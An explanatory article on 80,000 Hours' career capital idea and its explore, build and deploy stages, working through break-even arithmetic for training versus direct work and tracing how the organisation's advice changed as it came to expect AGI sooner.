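# Career capital or direct impact: 80,000 Hours' explore, build and deploy model

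## What are career capital and the three career stages?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011. It was called High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to help others. The current name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, Todd reasons that if someone could use those hours 1% better, it would be worth spending up to 800 of them, or 20 weeks of full-time work, finding out how.

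Much of the advice concerns timing. A 22-year-old who wants to help prevent pandemics could take a junior job at a charity now, or first spend several years becoming more useful. 80,000 Hours approaches this choice using the idea of career capital, which is roughly what the 22-year-old would gain in those years, and by dividing working life into three stages: explore, build and deploy.

### Career capital and where the term came from

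In *Career capital*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' online guide from May 2026, Todd uses "career capital" to mean anything a person builds up that puts them in a better position to make a difference or find a fulfilling career later. He divides it into five components.

Skills and knowledge are the most important kind of career capital. Daniel Ziegler, who could already program when he left college, wanted to do research on AI safety. He spent six weeks with a housemate studying deep reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, and read 20 to 30 key papers. That was enough to get him a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. Connections are people who might offer opportunities or become collaborators. Todd met the philosopher Toby Ord in 2009 by going to talks outside his own course, and through Ord he met MacAskill. Credentials are anything that proves a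 skill to an employer, such as a law degree or a coder's public projects. Character means traits such as honesty and sound judgement, which Todd thinks colleagues influence a lot. Runway is how long someone could live comfortably with no income. It depends on spending as well as savings, so a well-paid job may add little runway if it leads to expensive habits.

The EA Forum's *Career capital* entry lists four of these and leaves out character. Character differs from the others because it affects which goal a person picks, whereas someone can use skills, contacts or savings for any goal, good or bad.

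*The components of career capital and how they are acquired* (Sutherland, Naidu and colleagues, 2015) traces the concept of career capital to a 1994 paper by DeFillippi and Arthur, who divided it into knowing why (identity and motivation), knowing how (skills) and knowing whom (contacts). Inkson and Arthur played on the term in the title of *How to Be a Successful Career Capitalist* (2001). Todd credits the term to *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, a 2012 book by the computer scientist Cal Newport, but Newport only popularised it. He argues, according to *My notes from So Good They Can't Ignore You by Cal Newport*, that good jobs are rare and valuable, so anyone who wants one needs something rare and valuable to trade for it. Newport was writing about how to get enjoyable work, and 80,000 Hours applies the same argument to work that has impact.

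Sutherland and colleagues provide a little evidence on which components of career capital matter. They asked 200 professionals in South Africa to rate 27 components. Self-motivation and drive came first by a wide margin and a reputation for delivering came third, while educational qualifications came 14th, technical ability 20th and networking outside the company last. Three of the four groups of respondents each came from a single company, and they were rating what makes a career succeed by ordinary standards, so the ratings are weak evidence about impact. Still, they are a reason not to assume that building career capital means getting another degree.

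### The three stages and their ages

In 80,000 Hours' *3 key career stages* (2021), Todd summarized the whole strategy as "get good at something that lets you effectively contribute to pressing global problems." A person begins with best guesses about which long-term roles to aim for and revises them every one to three years.

Exploring means learning about those roles and testing them in ways that take little time or money, until one looks worth betting a few years on. Investing, which the current guide calls building, means making that bet and gaining the career capital that will most speed up progress on the chosen path, with a backup plan in case the bet fails. Deploying means using the accumulated career capital to work on the most pressing problems of the time.

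80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* describes how Jess, a maths and philosophy graduate, explored her options in the year after her degree. She spent several months in finance, expecting to dislike it, and ruled it out when she did. She spent more months trying out nonprofit work and reading about research areas, and talked to as many academics as she could. Those conversations led to an offer of a psychology PhD focused on how policymakers make decisions.

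By the time of the guide's audio edition, *How to make your career plan* (2023), 80,000 Hours had renamed the middle stage from "invest" to "building career capital". 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* in the 2026 guide keeps the ages, with small changes.

| Stage | 2021 article | 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 18–24 | 18–24 |
| Invest (2021) or build (2026) | 25–35 | 24–34 |
| Deploy | 36 and up | 34 and up |

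Deployment now starts two years sooner, but that probably means little, because the new age ranges share their boundary years and the old ones didn't. The guide's one-minute summary, 80,000 Hours' *How to have a fulfilling career that does good*, gives the same three stages without ages.

### Why explore first and deploy last

One reason to explore and build skills early is that there is more time left to use what you learn. Someone who discovers a better path at 23 can follow it for four decades, rather than the few years left at 60. Similarly, a person who learns public speaking at 22 can give talks until retirement. Exploring is also easier for young people because they can get internships and nobody expects them to stay in one job.

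How much exploration this justifies depends on how much better a path there might be. 80,000 Hours points out that if a search would uncover a path twice as good as the current best guess, it would in theory be worth spending half of a 40-year career searching, because 20 years on the better path would have as much impact as 40 on the original one. If the path were ten times as good, ten years of searching would leave 30 years with as much impact as 300 on the original path.

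Nobody has that kind of certainty, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the searcher has a one in ten chance of finding the better path, otherwise returns to the old one, and helps no one while searching. If the better path is twice as good, each year after the search is worth 1.1 ordinary years on average, and searching is worthwhile only if it takes less than about three and a half years. If the path is ten times as good, the average year is worth 1.9, and a search of nearly nineteen years would be worthwhile. The case for long exploration therefore depends heavily on some jobs being much better than others.

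80,000 Hours thinks career options differ greatly in impact. Its *This is your most important decision* argues that impact depends on how pressing the problem is, how large a contribution the path allows and how well the person fits it, and that these factors multiply, so doubling each gives eight times the impact. *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* puts the achievable gain at often ten times and sometimes over a hundred. These figures are judgements. The measured differences that first persuaded Todd were between health programmes in poor countries, and they don't directly show how much the careers open to one graduate differ. 80,000 Hours itself mentions regression to the mean as a reason for doubt, since whichever option looks best on rough estimates has probably been overestimated.

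80,000 Hours recommends spending 5–20% of a career exploring, or two to eight years. It starts from the secretary problem, a mathematical puzzle in which an employer sees candidates one at a time, can't go back to anyone passed over, and wants the single best. The optimal rule is to pass over the first 37% and then take the next candidate who is better than all of them. Applied to a 40-year career, that would mean exploring for nearly 15 years. 80,000 Hours recommends less mainly because the puzzle ignores the downsides of searching and counts a very good second best as a failure.

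The argument for the build stage also rests on how much jobs differ in impact. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) describes career capital as one of the main ways to reach the few jobs with outsized impact, so neglecting it can mean giving up a lot later for a small gain now. People also get much better at their work. 80,000 Hours reports that income usually peaks in the forties or fifties, on average at more than double its level at 25.

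The evidence fits the age bands only loosely. Todd writes that work skills grow most from about 25 to 35, but the US earnings figures he cites have pay rising fastest before that, by 6.5% a year at ages 18–24 against 3.3% at 25–34. Fields differ a great deal as well. Pure mathematicians and theoretical physicists do their best work at around 30, chemists at around 40, and American presidents first take office at 55 on average. A mathematician who waited until 34 to deploy would have let the best years go by. (In mathematics, admittedly, training and doing the work are hard to tell apart.)

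### Working out which stage applies

Age is only a first guess, and 80,000 Hours offered four questions in 2021 to refine it.

The more uncertain someone is about which roles fit them, the more it makes sense to explore, up to a point. A common mistake is waiting too long to bet on a role. The role only has to be worth betting on, and trying it is often the best way to test fit.

It is often worth continuing to invest in career capital for as long as a person is learning a lot and becoming more productive.

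Urgent opportunities to contribute can justify going straight to deployment, such as when a pandemic may be starting or someone has found an opening that won't recur. Short AI timelines, meaning an expectation that very powerful AI will arrive soon, can also make contributing more urgent.

Uncertainty about which problems will matter most in future affects what career capital a person should build more than which stage they should choose. Someone who doesn't know which will should prefer work that carries over between problems, such as management, journalism or the civil service, to a speciality like market stabilisation in developing economies.

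The answers to the four questions can conflict, as when someone is learning fast in a year when the opportunities are urgent. The questions come with no weights, so balancing the answers takes judgement. The stages are also looser than the age bands suggest. Todd describes them as what people most commonly emphasise at each age, and says that finding out about paths, building capital and having an impact are always worth something.

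Todd gives Kuhan as an example of someone who skipped ahead. Kuhan saw that being a student at Stanford gave them a good platform for spreading important ideas, and helped start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which has since helped hundreds of people learn about threats to humanity's survival. Todd adds that most people probably need to try many things first. This caveat is reasonable, since an organisation will tend to hear about the students for whom skipping ahead worked. Kate, whose story opens the 2026 chapter on career capital, also went straight to direct work, at a nonprofit. She soon found she couldn't progress further there, went back to the corporate sector for several years, and thinks she would have done better to start in that sector.

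People also repeat the stages. A 40-year-old who changes fields may return to exploring for a year or two. Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years when she decided to work on preventing pandemics. She joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy, and in under two years was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19.

### Keeping options open, and the trouble with consulting

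Many people who feel unsure about their careers try to keep their options open. In an early post on the 80,000 Hours blog, Todd called this very important, probably at least comparable to immediate impact, and used it to argue for career capital, but by 2021 he had turned against keeping options open.

He objects to how people use the advice. They put off working out which paths are best, take a middling route when they could commit to something that might go very well, and stay in jobs they don't want long term while telling themselves they are building career capital. 80,000 Hours saw the last of these most often in consulting and professional services. His one exception is for a person who can't choose between paths A and B, and can move easily from A to B but not back. For that person, A is the sensible place to start.

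He recommends pursuing a high-upside path with a backup plan instead of keeping options open. The person researches the options enough to make a best guess, tries it, and updates every few years. 80,000 Hours suggests ranking paths by how they would look in the best 10% of scenarios, trying one near the top, and switching if that scenario stops looking likely. This makes sense if failure would set the person back only a few months or years, because success can last for decades. The method suits academia, where people who leave after a PhD struggle to get back in, so a would-be academic can stay until outsized success looks unlikely and only then try something else.

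In the 2026 guide, the backup is a written plan with three levels. Megan Cansfield, who had studied in Beijing, planned to become an expert in multilateral relations and advise on AI treaties. This was her Plan A. Plan B was to work at a consulting firm focused on China or Asia, or to find other public-sector work. Plan Z, her fallback for paying the bills, was to return to corporate investigations.

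The build stage could become an excuse to stay in consulting. A 27-year-old consultant who eventually wants to work on pandemics might say the job is still building career capital. The question about learning doesn't rule this out, because consultants do learn. A comparison in 80,000 Hours' chapter on career capital is a stricter test. Two years at the consultancy Deloitte followed by a move to a nonprofit are better than two years at the nonprofit only if they lead to a significantly more senior role there. Otherwise, the consultant has given up two years of impact for nothing. Polk's route suggests there are quicker ways into pandemic policy.

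However, the comparison requires a career goal, so a consultant without one can't run the Deloitte test. *Should young EAs really focus on career capital* makes the general point, defining career capital as a resource for pursuing a career goal and warning against treating it as a catch-all answer. For people who remain extremely uncertain and can't explore further, 80,000 Hours recommends building the best transferable career capital they can. It suggests a startup over Deloitte, but a determined consultant could still use this advice to justify consulting. In 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, Todd also declines to condemn consulting outright, because many people he has worked with learned a lot there and moved on to something more meaningful, though this group leaves out consultants who stayed.

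As further checks, 80,000 Hours suggests setting a review date 6 to 24 months ahead and leaning towards quitting. For the second, it cites an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt in which 22,500 people who couldn't decide on a big life change tossed a coin. On important questions, those who made the change ended up 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the effect may shrink on replication. The result also concerns happiness among people who were already undecided, which a comfortable consultant may not be.

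The advice works much better for someone who has named the job they are preparing for and the date by which they should be ready than for someone who has done neither. Even then, people can misjudge which option would build more career capital. Todd hadn't come across the concept when he co-founded 80,000 Hours, and he suspects it would have steered him into investment management. Looking back, he thinks the nonprofit gave him more career capital than that job would have.

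## When does a year of preparation beat a year of direct work?

Someone with a target job and a date can use rough numbers to choose between preparing and starting now. A year of training takes the place of a year of direct work, meaning work that tackles a problem now, so it is worthwhile only if the person does enough extra good afterwards to make up for that year.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a person has N useful years left and would do one unit of good in each of them by starting direct work today. That comes to N units. If they first spend t years preparing, and have no impact while they do, they have N − t years left. Let g be the proportional gain from preparing, so that each remaining year produces 1 + g units. Preparation wins if

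(N − t)(1 + g) > N

which rearranges to

g > t / (N − t)

The fraction on the right is the break-even gain. The rule is a simplified illustration and doesn't come from 80,000 Hours. It weights every year equally, assumes the gain is permanent and leaves out whatever the person would have learned by working.

| Time spent preparing | 40 years left | 15 years left | 5 years left | 4 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
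| One year | 2.6% | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| Two years | 5% | 15% | 67% | 100% |
| Five-year PhD | 14% | 50% | cannot pay | cannot pay |

With 40 years left, almost any useful training is worth the time if its benefit lasts. Two years spent on a master's in public policy or the stint at Deloitte would have to raise impact by only 5% over the remaining 38 years. That looks like a much lower bar than the significantly more senior role that 80,000 Hours asks for in the Deloitte case. But if colleagues catch up with the former consultant within five years, the gain over those five years has to be 40%, which probably does mean a more senior role.

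To estimate realistic gains, 80,000 Hours uses income, which it admits is an imperfect measure. People who finish college earn around 50% more than high school graduates. If a four-year degree raised someone's impact by as much, it would break even if they had 12 useful years left when they started. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the final year alone adds roughly 30% to earnings and each of the first three only about 6%. On those figures, a student with one year to go needs a little over four useful years left to justify finishing. Caplan thinks employers reward the credential itself, so the graduate may not be 30% more capable, but the credential can still get them into an impactful job.

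Five years is optimistic for an American PhD. 80,000 Hours cites a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme. With 15 years left, that raises the break-even gain from 50% to 61%. In another study it cites, only 56% of students had finished within ten years. There may also be a shorter way to the same job. Bilal Chughtai left a cosmology PhD after a week, took a job that improved his programming and studied machine learning on the side. After several fellowships, he joined DeepMind sooner than he would have finished the PhD. He went there to research interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

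### Is a year for a 30% gain a good deal?

We can use the rule to check a claim in Todd's 80,000 Hours primer on AI careers, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Todd thinks a person who expects AGI soon should plan for the next 4 to 15 years, and that spending one of those years becoming 30% more productive or influential is "probably a good deal".

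A one-year investment with a 30% gain breaks even with about 4.3 years left, so Todd is right over nearly all of that range. With four years left, the person who trains does 3.9 units of good instead of 4. With 15 years left, they do 18.2 instead of 15. The gain is small with five years left, at 5.2 units instead of 5. 80,000 Hours uses this five-year example in its 2026 guide and concludes that the person comes out ahead "roughly speaking".

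The window is longer than the wait for AGI because Todd expects chances to help to continue after AGI arrives. He thinks AGI might come in three to five years, and that unusually good opportunities would continue for another one to ten, while AI speeds up research and society starts using the new systems. He expects the most pivotal moments to come when people first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures, so he wants people to be in the best possible position by then.

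If opportunities ended when AGI arrived, the window would be three to five years. The year of training would lose to direct work if the window were three or four years, and barely win if it were five. The one-to-ten-year extension is a judgement, and a reader could reasonably doubt it, since AI that can do most intellectual work might also do the work the person trained for.

If Todd is right that the pivotal moments come late, the simple rule undervalues preparation. With five years left, the break-even gain falls from 25% to 12.5% if the first year matters half as much as each later one. It rises to 50% if the first year matters twice as much, perhaps because few people are working on the problem yet. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines how the value of effort differs between timelines. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging all this into one "effective"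 time horizon, which depends mostly on the years a person considers crucial.

Losing an early year also matters more for people who build movements or communicate ideas, because their returns compound. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), thought an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also thought training was best done early, while research on a specific risk could often wait until people understood the threat better. But Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left decades to wait.

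Nobody knows their N. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord estimates about a one in five chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive within five years. He concludes that a book that takes five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For the same reason, he lists PhDs among the projects people may be dismissing too quickly.

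The break-even rule gives a similar answer. Suppose someone sees a one in five chance of having only five useful years and otherwise expects 30. If they start direct work now, they can expect 25 useful years on average. A five-year PhD would leave them none in the first case and 25 in the second, or 20 on average, so it would have to raise their yearly impact by 25% to break even. If they were sure of 30 years, it would have to raise it by 20%. The chance of being too late makes the PhD harder to justify, but by much less than "cannot pay" in the table might suggest.

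### Having an impact while training

So far the learner has done no good at all while learning, which is often too pessimistic. If they have a fraction f of their normal impact during training, they give up only t(1 − f) years, and the break-even gain falls to

t(1 − f) / (N − t)

A PhD student with 15 years left who keeps up half their normal impact during the PhD needs it to raise their later impact by 25%, instead of the 50% needed if they had no impact during it. Todd's year of training breaks even with less than three years left if the trainee keeps up half their normal impact that year.

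Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In the discussion of Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Elmore describes people who came for career advice and said a PhD was obviously out of the question, as if they could do nothing useful until they had one. Elmore disagrees, because a PhD student has some authority, often some income, flexible hours and a campus full of students to organise. Elmore used that position to organise for effective altruism at Harvard.

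Doing direct work during graduate school works best for people whose work is organising or writing. It helps less when the work needs a laboratory or a government post. It also takes time away from study, so a student who spends half the week organising may end up with a weaker PhD and gain less from it. Graduate school can also be stressful. In a voluntary survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 41% of graduate students had moderate to severe anxiety, compared with 6% of the general public, although students who were struggling may have been more likely to answer.

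### When the job is the better training

The table also assumes that people in direct work never improve, but they may learn as much from a job as from a course. Suppose a year of training would make someone 30% more productive and a first year in the job would make them 20% more productive. The trained person then gains only a tenth of a unit a year on the direct worker, so they take ten years to make up the unit they gave up while training, and need 11 useful years in all. If people learn more from the job than from the course, the trained person never catches up.

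Todd already allows for this by defining the 30% as the gain relative to whatever else the person would have done. This makes the target harder to reach, because many courses would make a new graduate 30% more productive than they are today, but far fewer would make them 30% more productive than a good job would have.

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why impactful work can be the fastest training. People discover which skills they lack and can learn those. They tend to be more motivated, others want to help them, and impressive results come more easily on a problem that few people work on. Sneha Revanur was in high school when she organised students against a California ballot measure on the use of algorithms in bail decisions. She turned that network into Encode, a youth movement on AI policy that later sponsored SB 53, a California law requiring companies to be more open about how they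 train the most advanced AI.

But Revanur may be as unusual as Kuhan, and Kate's first nonprofit job taught her less than she needed. The quality of the job matters more than whether it counts as direct work. 80,000 Hours advises that two years of excelling at something are probably better than four years of being mediocre at something directly relevant to AI.

The comparison also assumes that the person has a direct job to turn down. For someone with no offer, a year of training means giving up little impact, so almost any gain justifies it. The primer advises experienced people in that position to ask those already in the field what would best prepare them over the next 3 to 12 months. They can then apply again without having lost much time.

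### Skills that AI devalues or multiplies

Learning a skill is only worthwhile if the skill still matters when the person comes to use it. Ten years ago 80,000 Hours told a lot of people to learn to code, and for years that worked out well. In *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, part of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, Todd says that whether to learn to code is much more ambiguous now that AI can do so much of the coding. He also considers eight years of medical school much riskier than it used to be.

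If there is a one in three chance that AI takes over a skill before its owner has used it, a 30% gain is worth 20% on average, and a year spent on it breaks even at six years instead of 4.3. A longer course uses up more of the window and gives AI more time to catch up. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) therefore advises against long training periods. He recommends learning to use AI on real problems, along with management and strategy, which are harder to train AI to do because they are messy and take years to judge.

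AI can also make preparation more valuable. Todd expects that if progress continues, people will be able to direct hundreds of digital workers at whatever matters most. If that doubled everyone's output in later years, a year of direct work now would be worth half as much as a later one, and the break-even gain would halve. The gain from preparation would also grow for people who have the skills to direct AI.

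The same process could end the window. Todd describes a model by the research institute Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold until around 2037, then crash to zero once AI has automated the last tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely. Wages aren't the same as impact, but a skilled person's influence seems likely to follow a similar path, with some very productive years before a possible sudden end. This favours short training that finishes before those years begin.

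### Changing one's mind while waiting

The last assumption is that someone who prepares to do good will still want to when they are ready. *Empirical data on value drift*, an early post on the EA Forum, followed people who had been giving around 10% or 50% of their income, or doing something equivalent. Roughly half had drifted away from that level within five years. Most of those the author spoke to had been very confident that they would keep it up. The causes were often ordinary life changes such as starting work, moving city or having children.

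That sample had only 38 people. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, reviewed it alongside several others and found lower rates among people with close ties to the community. About ten of the 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014 had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. He estimates that the share of people who drop out or become less involved over five years ranges from about 10%, for highly engaged people with friends or colleagues in the movement, to 40%, for people who had pledged to donate but were otherwise not very involved. He says these estimates aren't especially robust, and he doesn't judge whether people left for good reasons.

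Some of this drift would happen whichever option a person chose, and that part just makes N smaller. Todd estimates that the most engaged people can expect to stay involved for about 30 of the 40 years ahead of them. Over 30 years instead of 40, the break-even gain for a five-year PhD rises from 14% to 20%.

Drift is more damaging when the preparation itself causes it. If five years away from the work added a 20% chance of never coming back, the break-even gain for the PhD over 40 years would rise from 14% to 43%. For a young person with a long horizon, this added risk would matter more than the lost years. Todd's figures aren't enough to determine how large the effect is, because people who stay close to the community were probably more committed to begin with.

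The remedies at least take little time. 80,000 Hours' *Should you wait to make a difference?* suggests giving 10% of income, making friends with other people who want to do good and publicly declaring that you intend to have a high-impact career. 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide suggests smaller steps, which are going to conferences, volunteering or giving 1%. Someone spending two years at Deloitte could do all of these without slowing their training, though a 1% donation is a much weaker tie than the friends and colleagues that Todd thinks keep people involved.

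## How has 80,000 Hours changed its advice as it expected AGI sooner?

80,000 Hours has changed its advice about preparation several times since 2014, and AI explains only some of the changes. *Should you wait to make a difference?*, published in October 2014 and updated in April 2017, advised people early in their careers to concentrate on career capital, because at that age they can usually do a lot to become more useful. After that, the advice depended on the problem. It favored helping early in a neglected field that is growing fast, because other people soon take the best opportunities. People lose less by waiting if the field is established.

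Although the article doesn't mention AI, its rule already leads to the later advice. Anyone who followed the rule and came to see AI as urgent, neglected and fast-growing would have had to put less weight on preparation.

### The retreat from flexible career capital

In 2014, 80,000 Hours advised people who didn't know which problems mattered most to build flexible career capital, such as marketing or management skills that are useful almost anywhere. By its December 2017 review, it thought this had gone wrong. Some of its most engaged readers were heading for consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship, which it thought were rarely the best start for someone focused on its top problems. It had encouraged them by putting consulting and entrepreneurship at the top of a list of careers. It now thought most people should enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate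 school.

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* gives several reasons. Someone who has chosen a problem usually gains more from skills specific to it, and can often get them in a job that already does good. Organisations in some priority fields also seemed to value a committed recruit now much more than the same recruit a few years later. A year later, 80,000 Hours said it should have been more sceptical of its survey's figures on how much organisations lose by waiting for recruits. That weakens the last reason, though 80,000 Hours didn't think it changed its core advice.

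80,000 Hours was slow to tell readers about its new view. It had hundreds of old pages and the equivalent of two full-time staff working on content. Todd drafted two major articles on career capital during 2018 but published neither. The old advice stayed in the online guide for about a year before anyone added a note.

### Graduates who couldn't get the jobs

Going straight into a priority path requires a job offer. 80,000 Hours had described "talent gaps" at organisations working on its top problems, and many readers concluded that able people could easily find work there. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) is a pseudonymous account by someone who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students. They applied for 20 positions in effective altruism in a year, spent seven to eight weeks of full-time work on the applications, and got no offers. They wrote that the community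 seemed to be begging for people and then explaining that it meant "capable people", not them.

The author withdrew from three of the 20 applications. Others did better, including a commenter who got into a research programme at Oxford that had rejected the author. But that commenter had spent at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018, which was possible because they had over $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents.

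Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that the term "talent-constrained" had especially misled recent graduates. By then, 80,000 Hours had switched to talking about shortages of specific skills, which Ngo expected to mislead people too, since influence also comes from contacts and credentials. Ngo did not blame 80,000 Hours alone, because jobs at effective altruist organisations carried high status and the people giving advice often held them.

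Ngo proposed that people spend the first few years of their careers building career capital, often outside the movement. New graduates take up their supervisors' time, and Ngo guessed that they need six months to two years to become a net benefit to their employer, though he called this guess very uninformed. He also thought they might be more than ten times as valuable after some years elsewhere, but was very uncertain about this. Even so, his advice suits graduates with no offers better than telling them to enter a priority path directly.

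### Whether a PhD depends on timelines

In 2023, 80,000 Hours again put more emphasis on preparation. That September it began publishing a series on useful skills, and said when introducing it that many readers were underrating career capital and choosing jobs for their immediate impact. It chose skills, such as policy, research and organisation-building, that it thought people needed to work on its top problems, and didn't go back to recommending general business training. It added that preparation was worthwhile even for people working on urgent problems, and that whether to do a machine-learning PhD depended little on AI timelines.

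Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, had set out the reasoning that spring in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). Lawsen used a Metaculus forecast whose median date for AGI was July 2027. Forecasters on the site gave a 41% chance that AGI was more than six years away, and a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, had already arrived. If the forecast is right, and work done after AGI is worthless, then a career delayed by six years keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective.

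Lawsen thought that a person's fit with a particular PhD could easily matter more than this. A PhD student is also closer to a junior researcher than to someone who has stopped working, and some do important research by their second year. Lawsen made exceptions for people who could get the job they wanted without a PhD, and warned that it is harder to work on the most advanced models in academia than in industry.

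A commenter replied that if AGI is coming sooner, a person should have to be a better fit before a PhD makes sense. This seems right because, by Lawsen's own figures, a six-year delay reduces the value of a career by more than half, and the reduction would be far smaller if AGI were many decades away. Fit may still decide the question for someone who would do brilliantly or terribly in a PhD, but timelines matter a lot for everyone in between.

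In 2023, 80,000 Hours was still warning people against rushing into AI work. In the 80k After Hours podcast episode *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*, Lawsen and Luisa Rodriguez listed feeling that you have to work directly on AI immediately as a common career mistake.

### The March 2025 decision to focus on AGI

AI had been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems since 2016, but the organisation had struggled to convey how much it cared about AI. In early 2020, an informal poll found that engaged members of the effective altruism community thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other priorities for the long-term future, two to five times more highly than its staff did. The organisation responded by promoting a wider range of problems and careers. By July 2022, it suspected that its recent content had played down AI too much.

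In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three main reasons. AGI seemed plausible by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. There was still time to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. And 80,000 Hours thought it could help more people use that time.

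The decision changed 80,000 Hours' work more than its views. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would set a higher bar for listing non-AI jobs on its job board. It kept its old articles online and continued to cover pandemics and other risks where they overlap with AI. It still didn't think everyone should work on AI, but it suggested that readers consider how to have an impact sooner, whatever problem they work on.

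Several people objected on the EA Forum. One commenter, Rocky, was excited about the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under a separate name, arguing that smaller groups couldn't quickly replace a trusted adviser with 13 years of experience across many causes. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, including those who doubted the timelines.

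80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate AI website and might still create one. But its main decision was how to use its existing staff and site, and the site didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained very important and said its older advice would still help people who were sceptical about AI. It conceded that it might lose some of its traditional audience, and that this might even reduce its impact on AI.

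The reply is convincing about AI but less so about the older advice. The career capital page had become outdated because nobody had time to revise it, and under the new strategy the non-AI pages would get less attention. Another commenter thought the change was smaller than it seemed, because 80,000 Hours had largely narrowed its focus to catastrophic risks and the long-term future years before.

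80,000 Hours has since moved its expected date for AGI slightly later. After January 2026, it changed "AGI by 2030" in the announcement to "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period a probability above 50%. It kept the strategy, which suggests that the case for it never depended on the 2030 date.

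### Advice by age and experience

In the 80,000 Hours primer on AI careers, Todd describes a much quicker way into useful work than anything in the 2014 advice. He says people with some experience, roughly those aged 25 and over, should spend 20–200 hours (at most five weeks of full-time work) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. If nobody hires them, they should work out the minimum extra skills, connections and credentials they need, and get those. Todd thinks this is realistic because few people have much expertise in transformative AI, so newcomers have less catching up to do than in most professions.

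Todd advises beginners to apply as well, especially for technical roles, since an entry-level job or fellowship may be the quickest way to learn. But he expects most of them to need at least one to three years to gain skills first. He suggests skills such as policy, cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering, partly because he expects them to keep people employable through the next wave of automation.

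All else equal, Todd suggests that people under 24 focus on career capital and people over 30 focus on using the skills they have. Those between 25 and 30 could do either. The 2021 career stages had people investing until 35, so the primer's advice to a 32-year-old who wants to work on AI is nearly the opposite. The 2026 guide still starts the deploy stage at 34, but it covers all kinds of careers. Age matters mainly because it suggests how much someone could still gain by preparing, and Todd adds that the answer depends a lot on a person's specific opportunities.

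### Shorter preparation in the 2026 guide

Penguin Random House published the new edition of the career guide as a book in May 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, it has two new chapters on AI but keeps its focus on having a fulfilling, high-impact career. Todd still warns against skipping career capital to do something meaningful straight away. He advises readers to compare jobs by their immediate value and by how much career capital they would add.

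The preparation he recommends is now mostly short or done on the job. His first suggestion is to work at a smaller, growing, high-performing organisation, partly because AI seems likely to replace routine junior office jobs at large firms. People also get promoted faster at growing organisations. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, a junior employee has about a one in 15 chance of promotion in three years at an organisation that isn't growing, compared with about one in three at one that doubles in size over that time. However, many small organisations are badly run, so applicants have to choose carefully.

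People who can't find a suitable job can spend 3 to 12 months learning a skill they can prove to employers, by taking a course, building a portfolio or studying intensively with a friend, as Daniel Ziegler did. Todd is more cautious about graduate school. The median American PhD takes 7.2 years from the start of graduate study, so someone who began in autumn 2026 would finish around the end of 2033, well into the period when 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is most likely to arrive. He thinks a one- or two-year master's in a quantitative subject is more attractive for many people, and suggests exploring for a year or two before starting any graduate degree.

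### Moving into AI safety within months

Todd described the quickest route in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A person first quickly learns about the main problems, the views on timelines and the organisations involved, using a reading list or an introductory course from the training organisation BlueDot. They then decide roughly how they could contribute. This needn't be through technical research, because organisations also report shortages of people in operations and communications.

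Next, they talk to as many people in the field as they can. Todd suggests asking what they should do now to be best placed to get a particular job in three months. They apply for jobs and fellowships, which last from three months to two years, and use any spare time for a project they can show to employers. If they get any offers, they take the best one and reassess after a year or two.

Todd says that many of these jobs are very competitive. Someone with no offers can spend one or two years learning a useful skill at a startup, in government or in another cause. They can also help from their current job by donating, explaining the risks to others or building political support. Todd thinks people should feel much more urgency than they did ten years ago, but this fallback is close to what Ngo recommended in 2019.

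The 2026 guide's main example of someone leaving a long course for a quicker route is Bilal Chughtai, the former cosmology student who went to Google DeepMind. He had accepted the PhD largely because he didn't know what else to do. COVID-19 had made other problems seem more urgent, and he realised he didn't want to be an academic cosmologist. He started to explore other problems after reading the 80,000 Hours guide. The job and fellowships that followed took much longer than three months.

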